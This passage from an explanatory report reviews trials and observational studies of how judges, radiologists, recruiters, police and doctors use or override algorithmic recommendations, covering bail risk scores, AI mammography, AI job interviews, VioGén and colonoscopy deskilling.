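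Time pressure in a laboratory does not reproduce workload well. Rosbach and colleagues used a ten-second countdown but note that pathologists usually feel rushed because of the number of cases waiting. *Trust or Verify*, the protocol for the trial in Pakistan, lists long shifts and falling vigilance among the pressures that could encourage uncritical acceptance. Most randomised tests of language models have used written cases or structured tasks, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out, so the clinician has no patient waiting for an answer.

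An experimenter usually doesn't mind whether a participant agrees with the machine, but an employer might. Under the Nevada plan, unemployment referees would trigger an investigation if they revised the AI's draft. A recruiter with 500 applications to clear by Friday has a good reason to accept the machine's ratings even if she distrusts them, and she might do so at work even if she performed well in every one of these experiments.

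## Randomised trials in courts, clinics and hiring

Unlike laboratory experiments, randomised trials inside working institutions involve real stakes, real workloads and tools that err at their normal rate. Researchers randomly assign which cases get the tool, so the two groups should be alike in everything else, and a difference too large to be luck must come from the tool. But researchers have less control than in a laboratory. They can't deliberately give judges wrong recommendations in real bail hearings, and they often can't find out which decision was right, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

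### Bail hearings in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes what was apparently the first randomised trial of a risk score in a criminal court, which ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. The commissioner, the judicial officer who holds the first hearing after an arrest, received a printout of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) only if the case number was even. Prosecutors didn't know which number came next, so they couldn't steer a case into either group.

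The printout gave the scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation from the county's own decision table. The recommendation was either a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, or cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before release. In every case the commissioner also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers could add facts such as the defendant's job or nearby family. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that both lawyers also saw the printout.

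PBS Wisconsin reported on a hearing for a man accused of attacking his fiancée. He had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail. The commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the PSA, ordering a signature bond. If the PSA printout changes decisions at all, it presumably does so mostly in close cases like this one.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared the commissioners' decisions with the recommendations, including recommendations the commissioners never saw. The main analysis covers 1,891 first arrests from the first year of the trial.

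| Commissioner's decision and PSA recommendation | No printout (943 cases) | Printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Commissioner signature bond, PSA cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Commissioner cash bail, PSA signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Commissioners agreed with the recommendation in about 70% of cases even when they hadn't seen it, and in 75.5% when they had. Seeing the printed recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, which removed roughly one disagreement in five.

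By coincidence, 705 people in each group got a signature bond, or about 75%. A county that watched only its overall release rate would not have noticed that the printout changed who got one. With the printout, the share who had to pay rose from 43% to 52% among defendants for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and fell slightly among those with the milder recommendation.

Griffin and colleagues reported the final results, from all 30 months of cases, in January 2024. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout and 58% when the commissioner didn't. But they found no significant difference in new crimes, missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly conclude that such tools have had at most modest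 effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### What the null result can rule out

The first-year data, at least, are not enough to support Griffin and colleagues' claim that the PSA "simply had no effect" on these outcomes. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from Imai and colleagues' published counts, without adjusting for differences between defendants.

| Outcome | No printout | Printout | Plausible effect of the printout |
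|---|---|---|---|
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% | −4.7 to +3.4 points |
| Missed court date | 29.3% | 29.7% | −3.6 to +4.6 points |
| New violent criminal activity | 5.2% | 6.3% | −1.0 to +3.2 points |

These data make it very unlikely that the printout cut new crime from 28% to, say, 22%, but they can't rule out a fall to 24%, which courts would welcome. For violent crime, they are compatible with a small fall but also with an alarming rise from 5.2% to 8.4%. A trial would need about 3,400 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in new crime from 28% to 25%. The 1,891 cases are about 40% of those enrolled, so even the full trial was too small for that.

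There is also reason to expect a tiny effect, because Griffin and colleagues estimate that the choice of bail changed whether defendants stayed out of trouble in only about 5% of cases. If the printout changes 6% of decisions, and 5% of those changes affect what the defendant does, then the printout changes the outcome in about 3 cases in 1,000. Detecting that would take hundreds of thousands of cases. Griffin and colleagues' other explanation is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. They call both explanations their best guesses. If the first is right, the trial is largely evidence about bail, and a risk score might have more effect where the decision has a larger influence on people's later behaviour.

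### Comparing the commissioner with the tool

Commissioners could in principle have made better decisions without any visible fall in crime, for example by demanding cash from fewer people who were no risk. To test this, Ben-Michael and colleagues count false positives, here cash bail for someone who would have behaved on a signature bond, and false negatives, here a signature bond for someone who then commits an offence or misses court. The difficulty is that nobody can observe how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment gets around part of it:

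1. Chance made the two groups alike, so the same share of each would have behaved on a signature bond.
2. Each of these people either got a signature bond, and the records show that they behaved, or got cash bail unnecessarily.
3. So if the printout group has one more well-behaved person on a signature bond per 100 cases, it must have one fewer unnecessary cash bail per 100.

In the published counts for new crime, 52.4% of defendants without a printout got a signature bond and had no new crime recorded, compared with 53.1% of defendants with a printout. Unnecessary cash bail therefore fell by about 0.7 percentage points. False negatives fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement on any of the three outcomes.

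The PSA never decided a case alone, but the researchers know what it recommended in each one, so they can put limits on how it would have performed. In the group without a printout, following the PSA would have moved 195 people from a signature bond to cash bail and 89 the other way. Of the 705 people on signature bonds, 36 went on to commit a recorded violent offence. The assumptions most favourable to the PSA are that all 36 were among the 195 and that none of the 89 would have committed one. The PSA would then have avoided 36 false negatives, but it would have added 159 unnecessary cash bails and removed 89, a net increase of 70. That is 34 more errors in total. Ben-Michael and colleagues' calculation follows the same logic but also allows for chance and for differences between defendants, and they too found that the PSA alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail.

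The PSA was harsher than commissioners working without it. It recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while they imposed it on 25%, and most of the extra people were no danger. How bad that is depends on how one weighs unnecessary cash bail against false negatives. For violent crime, the data favour the commissioners if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a false negative. If a violent crime is considered ten times as bad as an unnecessary cash bail, the data don't clearly favour either. The researchers also had Llama 3, a language model from 2024, decide from the same inputs. It was too harsh as well, though results from one old model are weak evidence about current ones.

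*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a sister trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges were much harsher than the PSA. The judges made the first decision from paper files, with no hearing. They released 18% of defendants without cash bail when they didn't have the PSA and 24% when they did. In Dane County, the tool's recommendations would have reduced defendants' liberty if commissioners had always followed them, while in Utah the recommendations got some people released. Whether a risk score reduces a defendant's options depends a great deal on the judge it advises and on the local table that turns scores into recommendations.

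### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish screening. According to Lund University, software in the MASAI trial scored the scans of half the women for risk and used the scores to send each scan to one radiologist or two. It also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the software couldn't clear a woman by itself, but it replaced most of the second readings. Screen-reading work fell by 44%, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). If each scan normally gets two readings, this leaves an average of about 1.1, so only about one scan in eight still had a second reader.

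*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which cover almost 106,000 women. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| Result | Two radiologists | AI with one or two radiologists |
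|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's designers had decided in advance to accept the new method if it raised interval cancers by less than 20%. The rate with AI-supported screening was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because the upper end was just below the limit of 1.20, the researchers could conclude that AI-supported screening met their standard, but not that it prevented interval cancers. ecancer reported that it "reduces the rate" of later diagnoses by 12%, although the confidence interval includes the possibility of no reduction.

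The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. The published rates correspond to about 340 cancers found at screening in the AI group and about 260 in the other, and to roughly 82 and 93 interval cancers, which surfaced after screening. The AI group therefore had almost 80 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within the follow-up period. Some of the women with these cancers will have benefited from earlier treatment, but others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. It is somewhat reassuring that the increase was in invasive cancers, because overtreatment is more often a worry with cancers still confined to the ducts or lobules where they began.

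The Swedish result is consistent with the laboratory finding that wrong suggestions mislead even very experienced radiologists, because software that is rarely wrong can improve overall results even if radiologists accept many of its errors. The trial can't show how often radiologists accepted its errors. It also had no group in which software read the scans alone, so it can't show how much the remaining radiologist adds. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, it was the only randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening to have reported results by early 2026.

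### AI job interviews in the Philippines

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a trial of software that interviews job applicants but leaves the hiring decision to people. Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that fills entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the company randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision. It used the same interview guide as the recruiters, with up to 14 topics and follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test, and a recruiter reviewed the interview and test results before deciding whether to make an offer.

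Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% of those in the human group, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. The 1,891 bail cases in Dane County would have been too few to detect a difference of one percentage point, but this comparison covers 53,660 applications. Only 15% of the recruiters surveyed predicted more offers after AI interviews, and 48% predicted that fewer of the people hired would stay.

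The transcripts suggest that recruiters made the extra offers because the AI covered more topics and was more consistent, which gave them more information. Recruiters might also have been more generous to applicants they hadn't interviewed themselves, and they did give those applicants higher interview scores. But one would then expect the additional hires to be worse, and among people who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to remain after a month. The revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired, a result that the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes as narrower than the others. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the company after the study ended. The researchers had registered their plan before seeing the results, which makes it harder to pick favourable ones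 afterwards.

When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI interviewer, and those with lower test scores were more likely to do so. A human made the decision either way, so applicants were choosing only who would ask the questions, and their choice doesn't show that people want software to decide. Convenience may explain some of the preference, as eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* notes. The procedure also favoured the AI, because if an applicant didn't choose in time, the AI agent phoned, explained how it worked and then asked for a choice. Five per cent of applicants ended their AI interview because they didn't want to speak to an AI, and technical problems affected another 7%.

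The company did automate an earlier decision, using a program to score online applications on how much detail people had given and screen out those below a threshold before random assignment. The experiment didn't vary that step, so it can't show whether the program turned away good applicants. *Better Together* (2025) describes a design that comes closer to answering the question about the recruiter's judgement. All candidates first complete an AI interview, and the experiment then randomly selects which recruiters see the AI's report on the candidates' skills. But only about a quarter of invited applicants finished the 30-to-40-minute interview, so an employer that requires one may lose most of its applicants before a recruiter has judged any of them.

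### Control that outcomes don't measure

A person kept the final decision in all three trials. In Dane County, the software gave advice, and commissioners decided about as well as before. Results improved in Sweden, where software took over most second readings, and in the Philippines, where it took over the interview. Perhaps software helps more when it does part of the work than when it recommends a decision to an experienced official, though three trials in three fields can't establish a rule. Neither of the successful trials compared the same reviewers' judgements of the same material with and without a recommendation, so the improvements don't show that people are good at correcting software.

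The trials also don't show that reviewers kept their autonomy. Suppose one commissioner reads the printout, checks it against the police account and agrees, while another agrees because disagreeing takes effort. If their defendants get the same bail and have the same arrest rates, a trial that counts arrests can't distinguish the two commissioners. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) found that bail types and amounts varied less with the printout than without it. That might mean that commissioners treated similar defendants more alike, which would be fairer, or that they paid less attention to what was unusual about a case. To tell which, researchers would have to record a provisional decision before the commissioner saw the printout, then look at what changed and why.

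Jabarian and Henkel found that recruiters in the Philippines gave less weight to the interview and more to the language test after AI interviews. The company had told them to apply the same criteria to everybody, and the change was apparently unintended. Recruiters also needed about twice as long to review an AI interview, according to eWeek. An applicant who interviews well and tests badly might reasonably object to the change in weighting, but it can't be seen in the number of offers.

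Ben-Michael and colleagues have to assume that the printout affects a defendant's behaviour only through the bail decision. That assumption is safest if the defendant doesn't know whether the commissioner had the printout. In Utah, where there was no hearing, defendants had no way to know. But a defendant who doesn't know about a score can't correct a wrong entry in it or argue that it misses how his life has changed. A trial that doesn't tell defendants about the score gives a cleaner estimate of its effect on crime, but can't measure what they would have done with the information.

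Months of random assignment also can't show what happens when a tool becomes routine. The same commissioners handled cases with and without the printout, so they constantly practised deciding without it and may have carried habits from one kind of case to the other. That practice ended on 3 January 2020, four years before the final report, when staff began printing the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody, as Clark-Bernhardt (2019) had announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

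## Observational studies of overrides and lost skill

Most courts, hospitals and employers adopt software without running a trial, so researchers usually work from ordinary records. These records cover far more decisions than trials do and show people using a tool routinely, sometimes for years. US judges often reject recommendations, and in the most detailed study of their overrides, most judges would have done better to follow the tool. Spanish police officers who use a similar tool for domestic violence almost never reject its scores, but that doesn't show whether they review the scores well.

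### Missing outcomes and mixed motives

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and jails 20, and 16 of the 80 miss a court date. As in the bail trials, nobody can observe what the other 20 would have done. If they would have behaved like the people the judge released, 4 of them would have missed court, and an algorithm that would have freed them looks safe. But the judge may have jailed them for a reason that isn't in the records, such as a false address. In that case, 12 of them might have missed court, and the algorithm would be much less safe than it looked. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the selective label problem.

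They call the other difficulty the omitted payoff problem. A judge who spares a high-risk 19-year-old from prison may have predicted the risk correctly but decided that prison would be wrong anyway. Researchers who count this as a bad prediction assume that she cares only about risk. Bail suits this research better than sentencing because the law limits what a bail judge may consider, while a sentence is also a punishment.

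### How New York judges ranked defendants

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared an algorithm with New York City judges, using arrests from 2008 to 2013. Within a given courtroom and shift, chance more or less determines which judge gets which case, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. That allows a comparison that needs no guesses about people in jail:

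1. Take the defendants whom lenient judges released. The records show how each of them behaved.
2. Rank them by the algorithm's predicted risk, and "jail" the riskiest on paper until the jailing rate matches that of a strict judge.
3. Compare the misconduct that remains with the misconduct under the strict judge.

In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge releases 80 of 100, and 15 miss court. The strict judge prevents three missed hearings by jailing ten more people. If six of the ten riskiest people released by the lenient judge missed court, the algorithm would prevent six by jailing those ten instead. In the real data, the algorithm could have matched the stricter judges' reduction in crime while jailing fewer than half as many additional people.

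The study's best-known figures come from a larger simulation in which the algorithm makes all the decisions. Crime falls by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or the jail population falls by up to 41.9% with no more crime. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, "crime" mostly means failing to appear in court. The simulation requires assumptions about defendants whom even lenient judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues tried several assumptions, and also checked whether concern about violent crime or racial inequality could explain the judges' choices.

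The judges seem to have had the most trouble with the riskiest defendants. They released 48.5% of the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Strict judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole risk range instead of starting with the riskiest. Judges also gave the current charge too much weight, so they often released high-risk people arrested for minor offenses and often jailed low-risk people facing serious charges.

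Even a model trained to imitate the judges prevented more crime than the judges did, probably because it kept their usual way of deciding without the day-to-day variation. That variation is also bad for defendants, who cannot plan around or argue against a judge's passing reaction.

Researchers can't tell from an average gain how many judges make mistakes. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, devised a test for this. The test compares defendants of the same race and age group, and allows that a judge may be as strict with that group as she likes and may know things the records leave out. But if she predicts well, the people she releases shouldn't miss court more often than the people she jails would have. Random assignment of cases to judges lets researchers put an upper limit on the rate for the people she jailed. If the high-risk people she released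 missed court more often than the low-risk people she jailed could possibly have, no level of strictness explains her choices.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 busiest judges, who had each heard at least 5,000 cases. Five to eight of them (20% to 32%) failed, depending on which characteristics the researchers allowed the judges to care about. The judges who failed treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. Their largest errors all concerned the safest or riskiest fifth of defendants, and every judge passed when the test covered only defendants in the middle.

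A tool might therefore help most in cases that ought to be easy. This is a little surprising, because one would expect advice to matter most in close cases, as in the Dane County hearing. Both could be true, since a judge may be most willing to take advice in close cases even if other cases are where it is needed most.

The test still depends on an assumption about what judges value. If a judge wants to spare people with young children and the researchers haven't allowed for that, her leniency can look like a mistake. Rambachan found that using an algorithm in place of judges where they make systematic mistakes improves on the existing decisions. The results of replacing every decision were less clear and depended on how bad one thinks a needless detention is.

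### Sentencing in Virginia

In these simulations, the algorithm decides and nobody overrides it. Virginia's courts began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s, but judges kept the final decision. A score below a threshold led to a recommendation against jail or prison.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just below and just above the risk-score threshold for recommending leniency, who should be nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those who barely qualified for leniency were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score clearly influenced judges, but they still rejected 57% of recommendations for diversion and 27% of those against it.

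To find the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who were eligible for scoring with those who weren't, before and after the tool was introduced. They found that judges had shifted punishment from people with low scores to people with high scores, while the total stayed the same. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, the opposite of what one would expect if they were developing automation bias.

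Youth was the main reason judges' decisions differed from the tool's recommendations. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Relative to older defendants, adopting the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and lengthened their sentences by 12%. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 points and 53%.

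These overrides may not be errors. A judge can accept that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think him less to blame than a 40-year-old. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier research, including the New York study, mistook some of this leniency for bad prediction. Their objection is strong for sentencing, where blame is a legitimate consideration, but weaker for bail, at least in law. Even then, a judge may hate jailing teenagers, whatever the statute lets her consider.

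The same discretion looks much worse on race. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened racial gaps statewide, but gaps did widen in the courts where it seemed to have the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants with the same scores. A lawmaker who wants judges to override the tool to spare the young would also have to weigh this racial disparity in leniency.

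The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes that strictly following the recommendations would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for young defendants. The reoffending data can't settle which outcome is better. Virginia could have decided openly, in advance, how much weight the recommendation should give to youth, but instead each judge decided alone.

### Which judges gain by overriding

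In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed a way to measure whether an override improves a prediction. They examined 37,855 bail cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The 62 judges saw risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 18% of the recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. Because the tool recommended detention in only about 16% of cases, judges detained defendants against its advice about as often as they released them against it.

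A judge might override the algorithm because she wants to release more people than its designers did. To control for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If she released 85% of defendants, they compared those defendants with the 85% whom the algorithm scored as safest. If her group missed court or got arrested more often than the algorithm's group would have, her overrides made the predictions worse. The algorithm's group includes some people she jailed, so the researchers estimated how they would have behaved from defendants with similar scores whose judges released nearly everyone with such scores.

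By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10%, about six judges, beat the algorithm.

These six or so judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of facts left out of the algorithm. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were too hard on people with out-of-state addresses. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on pretrial release. The better judges were much less likely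 to have had careers in law enforcement, but the two groups had similar years of experience.

The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the 10% reliably, so a court couldn't use these data to let only its best judges override the tool. With 62 judges, the explanations for why some did better are also tentative. The result also reflects a process in which judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. They usually asked the defendant nothing, so the defendant had almost no chance to dispute the score. A judge who questions defendants might learn more that justifies an override.

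The Dane County trial suggests the opposite, since its commissioners imposed less unnecessary cash bail than the tool would have. The studies used different tools and measures of success, and the hearings also differed because Dane County's commissioners heard from the lawyers before deciding. Overrides may be more useful when the reviewer has information that the tool lacks, but nobody has tested this by varying what reviewers know in otherwise similar courts.

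### Following advice to release

In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) compared judges by how often they accepted a recommendation to release. Fifteen per cent of judges accepted it less than 40% of the time, and 22% accepted it more than 70% of the time. Judges who followed the advice at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it at a low rate, yet reoffending was no higher among the defendants assigned to them. Racial disparities in their detention decisions were also smaller. If these findings hold, the judges who rejected the advice were jailing many people without improving safety.

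This is good evidence for releasing more people but weaker evidence for deferring to software. A judge who releases everyone follows every recommendation to release without reading any of them. Researchers also have to look at recommendations to detain to separate leniency from deference.

*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) examined 251,917 arraignments, the hearings soon after an arrest, from 2021 to 2023. The city's current tool recommended release without conditions for 88% of people. Judges complied in 83% of misdemeanour cases, 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases. For most charges, judges in the Bronx were the most likely both to follow a recommendation to release and to ignore a recommendation against it, presumably because they were simply more lenient.

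In violent felony cases where the tool recommended release, 43% of white defendants and 26% of Black defendants were released. The 17-percentage-point gap shrank to 9 after the researchers accounted for other differences, largely because judges gave extra weight to criminal history and unstable housing, which the score already includes. Judges who count an old conviction that the tool has already counted may believe they are adding their own judgement.

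But the New York researchers could not tell whether judges had looked at the recommendation, so the 70% of violent felony cases in which judges departed from it may include many in which they never considered it. The tool predicts only whether people will return to court. New York law also lists factors that the tool leaves out, such as a history of using firearms, so judges who apply that list can't always follow the tool's recommendation.

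### Police officers who rarely disagree

VioGén, a system run by Spain's Interior Ministry since 2007, estimates the risk that a man will again attack a woman who has reported him. An officer interviews the woman and fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level that determines how much protection the police give her. Officers accepted that level in about 95% of cases, according to an external audit that the Eticas Foundation published in 2022. They could raise it but not lower it.

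The person affected here is mainly the woman, and the dangerous error is rating her risk too low. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a review of the killings of 98 women whom the system had assessed found that 55 had been rated at negligible or low risk. These deaths show that ratings can be badly wrong, but they don't show how often officers should have intervened. Most women in the system have a negligible or low rating, so even a good tool would leave some victims in those groups. Judging the officers would require knowing whether the interviews in these cases contained warning signs that were absent from the many similar cases without a killing.

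The 5% may also understate how much officers influence the result. The software calculates the level from the officer's answers, so an officer who thinks a woman is in danger can interpret a vague reply as a threat, which may raise the level without a recorded override. The officer's answers can also be incomplete, because a woman who is frightened, or who is interviewed an hour after an assault, may leave out the most important facts. An officer who trusts the result has little reason to ask again.

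Judges and police officers do different jobs in different countries, so comparing their override rates can't show what causes the gap. Liability is one likely reason. A judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble. The Minneapolis Fed explains that this imbalance may push decision-makers towards harshness. A recommendation changes their incentives because they can cite it if things go wrong.

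Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* has the best evidence for this. Some bail cases came with a recommendation and others didn't, so the study could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk prediction. A lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks the recommendation made leniency less risky for the judge. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders was designed to allow longer sentences for those at high risk, yet incarceration and sentence lengths fell after it was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores protected judges from political criticism for being lenient.

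For a Spanish officer, accepting the software's risk level is probably the safer choice. If she accepts "low" and the woman comes to harm, she followed the ministry's system. If she raises the level, her colleagues have to find time for extra checks and patrols. The decision-maker's independence also matters. Unlike judges, officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement have superiors who set policy, and they have almost never released someone their tool recommended detaining.

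Workload only partly explains how often reviewers override a tool. The mid-Atlantic judges spent under five minutes on a hearing but overrode the tool in 18% of cases. A judge has to write an order anyway, and she can reject a recommendation just by ordering something else. In VioGén, the software's level stands unless the officer takes a further step to change it, and officers had no way to lower it. A hurried reviewer will tend to do whatever takes the least effort, so the same time pressure could produce many overrides in one system and hardly any in another.

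Uneven compliance can also affect fairness. Albright found that lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others. This can be consistent with the RAND finding that gaps shrink as judges follow the advice more, since a recommendation helps defendants equally only if their judges are equally willing to follow it.

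### Doctors after three months with AI

A reviewer who rarely disagrees may also lose the ability to notice when she should. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the live video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors performed without the software after they had become used to it.

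Four Polish centres introduced the software at the end of 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had AI, so doctors couldn't reserve it for difficult patients. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients.

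The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the association with AI remained. But a comparison of before and after can't rule out other changes at the same time. The centres' examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more rushed. The detection rate with AI was about 25%, also below the earlier unaided rate. Since the software is supposed to help doctors find more, this suggests that something besides lost skill affected the rates, perhaps the workload or a change in who came for an examination.

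The doctors may have got used to waiting for the software to mark adenomas and searched less actively when it was off. They seem unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months, since each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The lead researchers told GI & Hepatology News that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, and described it as a change in behaviour. A bad habit would be easier to correct than a lost skill, but patients examined before it was corrected would be no better off.

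The study covers one country and a short period, and other hospitals need to repeat it. A stronger design would compare centres that adopt the software with similar centres that don't, over the same months and with the number of examinations held steady. It would also run longer, to show whether unaided detection keeps falling, levels off or recovers.

If the effect is real, it weakens human review in the cases where review is supposed to help, which are those the software gets wrong. Suppose a hospital's software gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. Doctors correct 30 of those errors and spoil 18 correct results, which leaves 88 errors. If they lose half their ability to spot errors, they correct only 15 and still spoil 18, which leaves 103 errors, more than the software makes alone. The decline might go unnoticed, because the combined results would still look good and the doctors would override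 the software less often, which could also happen if the software had improved.

The problem may be greater for people who start their careers with the software, because a trainee who always has the marks on the screen may never acquire the skill that the experienced Polish doctors already had. The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial had presumably also learned to read scans before AI was common, so the trial's good results may depend partly on a kind of training that the software will make rarer. Hospitals could protect against this by having doctors do some examinations without the software and measuring how well they do, though patients might reasonably ask to be examined with it.

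### What an override rate can show

| Setting | How often reviewers depart from the output | Evidence on whether they should |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia sentencing | 57% of recommendations for diversion, 27% of those against | Many overrides spared the young; some favoured white defendants |
| Mid-Atlantic bail | 12% of recommendations to release, 54% of those to detain | 90% of judges predicted worse than the tool |
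| New York City bail | 17% of recommendations to release for misdemeanours, 70% for violent felonies | Judges may not have considered the tool |
| VioGén | About 5%, upwards only | No comparison of accepted and changed levels |

The mid-Atlantic judges who improved on the tool and those who did worse than it overrode it at similar rates, so an auditor who saw only those rates could not have told the two groups apart. Lawyers and regulators like override rates because they are easy to collect, and Colorado's rules count a decision against the software as evidence of independent review.

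A low override rate is also hard to interpret. Officers who accept 95% of VioGén's risk levels might be checking each one carefully and usually agreeing, or they might not be checking at all. The laboratory experiments could distinguish the two by planting a few wrong outputs, but doing that with a live report of violence would be unacceptable. The police could instead give officers old cases with known outcomes and see which levels they change.

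Override rates are more useful when broken down. If reviewers override mainly in favour of one racial group, or stop overriding in the month when managers raise their quota, something has probably gone wrong, though the pattern only shows where to investigate. In New York, the breakdown by charge and race revealed much more than the overall rate would have.

Angelova and colleagues report that a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who more often overrode a job test's recommendations ended up with worse hires. This casts doubt on the assumption that a manager's instinct improves hiring, but some overrides may still be justified. Finkelstein and co-authors found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

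## What lawsuits and internal documents show

An override rate doesn't show why reviewers agree with the software. Their managers may have set a target, or they may have only a few seconds for each case. Outsiders rarely learn about these pressures unless an employee leaks documents, or a court or legislature forces a company to hand them over. Experiments can't easily reproduce them, because participants don't risk losing their jobs for disagreeing with the software.

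Lawsuits are a biased source, though. They begin with people who lost something, so they can't show how often a tool treats people well. The complaint that opens a case contains allegations chosen by one side's lawyers, and a US judge deciding whether the case can proceed must generally assume that the factual allegations are true. An allegation is therefore weaker evidence than an admission by the other side or a finding by a court or official investigation.

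### Gene Lokken's stay in a nursing facility

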